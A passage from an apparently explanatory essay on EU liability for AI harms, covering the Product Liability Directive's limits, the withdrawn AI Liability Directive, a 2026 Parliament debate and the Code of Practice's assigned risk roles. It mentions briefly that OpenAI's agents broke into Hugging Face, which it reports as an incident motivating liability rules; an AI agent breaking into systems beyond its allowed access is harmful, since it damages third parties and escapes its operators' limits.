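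The presumptions also give manufacturers a reason to keep good records and understand their own systems. A company has a chance of rebutting the presumption if it can reconstruct what the boiler's controller did, but may have little evidence to offer if it deleted its logs.

### The damage that the Directive leaves out

The Directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the property was for professional use only, and the loss or corruption of data, unless the data was used for professional purposes, even in part. Only people, not companies, can claim. Purely financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy are not enough on their own to support a claim.

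The Directive therefore doesn't cover the loan applicant's €600 in extra interest or the recent arrivals' refusals. It wouldn't have helped Moffatt with his fare or the Dutch parents with their debts. It does cover harms like the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom the Uber vehicle killed.

The applicant may have a claim under other laws. Article 82 of the GDPR gives people a right to compensation for damage caused by a breach of the regulation, and a careless failure to keep payment records accurate could be such a breach. National laws on negligence and discrimination may also apply. But none of these laws include the new Directive's presumptions about complex products.

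A second proposal, the European Commission's 2022 AI Liability Directive, would have narrowed this gap. It covered claims that depend on somebody's fault. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a claimant proved that a company had breached a relevant duty of care, the court could have presumed, under certain conditions, that the breach caused the system's output. National law would have determined which kinds of damage counted, so in some countries the proposal could have helped people who suffered discrimination or financial loss. The applicant would still have had to prove fault.

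The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) links the withdrawal to the Commission's drive to simplify EU law and make the bloc more competitive.

The European Parliament argued about the decision in October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and urged the Commission to bring the law back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, pointed out that people hold a manufacturer liable when its phone charger explodes, and wanted a law that also covers the testing and development of AI. On the other side, Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, said that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook, parts of which aren't yet in force. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, has also said repeatedly that the Act is enough to deal with autonomous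 agents, according to Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

The dispute doesn't follow party lines exactly. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, told Jahangir that several members had spoken about gaps in the law after recent incidents. One was Axel Voss, a centre-right German member who led Parliament's work on the withdrawn directive. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested liability rules for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. He did so after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

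Kokalari has a reasonable point about timing, because nobody yet knows how well the AI Act or the new Product Liability Directive will work. But the texts have some gaps that waiting won't close. A fine under the AI Act goes to public funds, not to the person harmed. The Product Liability Directive doesn't let a company such as Hugging Face claim compensation, and it covers products on the market, which probably leaves out an agent that a developer is still testing internally. The case for a new law is therefore strongest for financial loss, discrimination and harm during testing, though the 2022 text wasn't necessarily the right way to cover them.

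### Named roles inside AI companies

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) deals with an earlier stage, when a company decides who will be responsible for its models' risks. The Code is voluntary, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Commitment 8 applies to the most capable models, those that could cause large-scale or "systemic" harm. A company that signs up to it must divide four responsibilities among its board, its executives and the teams below them:

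| Responsibility | What it involves | Who might hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and reduces the risks | A risk committee of the board |
| Ownership | Managing the risks, including the response to serious incidents | The head of research or of product |
| Support and monitoring | Helping the owners manage the risks and checking how they do it | A chief risk officer |
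| Assurance | Telling the board or another independent body whether the measures are adequate | The head of internal audit, with outside auditors where appropriate |

The table shows who holds responsibility under an arrangement that the Code presumes to be sufficient, though companies can choose another. Under that arrangement, the executive in charge of support and monitoring must not also run research or product development. Otherwise the same person could approve a risky model and then decide whether the approval was sound. The company must also give everyone who holds responsibility enough staff, money, information and computing power to do their jobs. Without the authority to delay a release, a head of research would be only nominally responsible for the risk.

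This resembles the blank check in that senior people take on responsibility before anything has gone wrong. But they accept a role with duties they can carry out, not blame for whatever happens. The Code doesn't make them personally liable or give people outside the company a claim against them.

Having one executive clearly responsible would have been useful in a case like the Medicare breach, which OpenAI reported weeks after documenting it. If the breach fell within the Code's scope, the company's board could ask that executive to account for the delay. An Australian parliamentary committee could also ask the executive to appear, but Commitment 8 would not oblige the company to send them.
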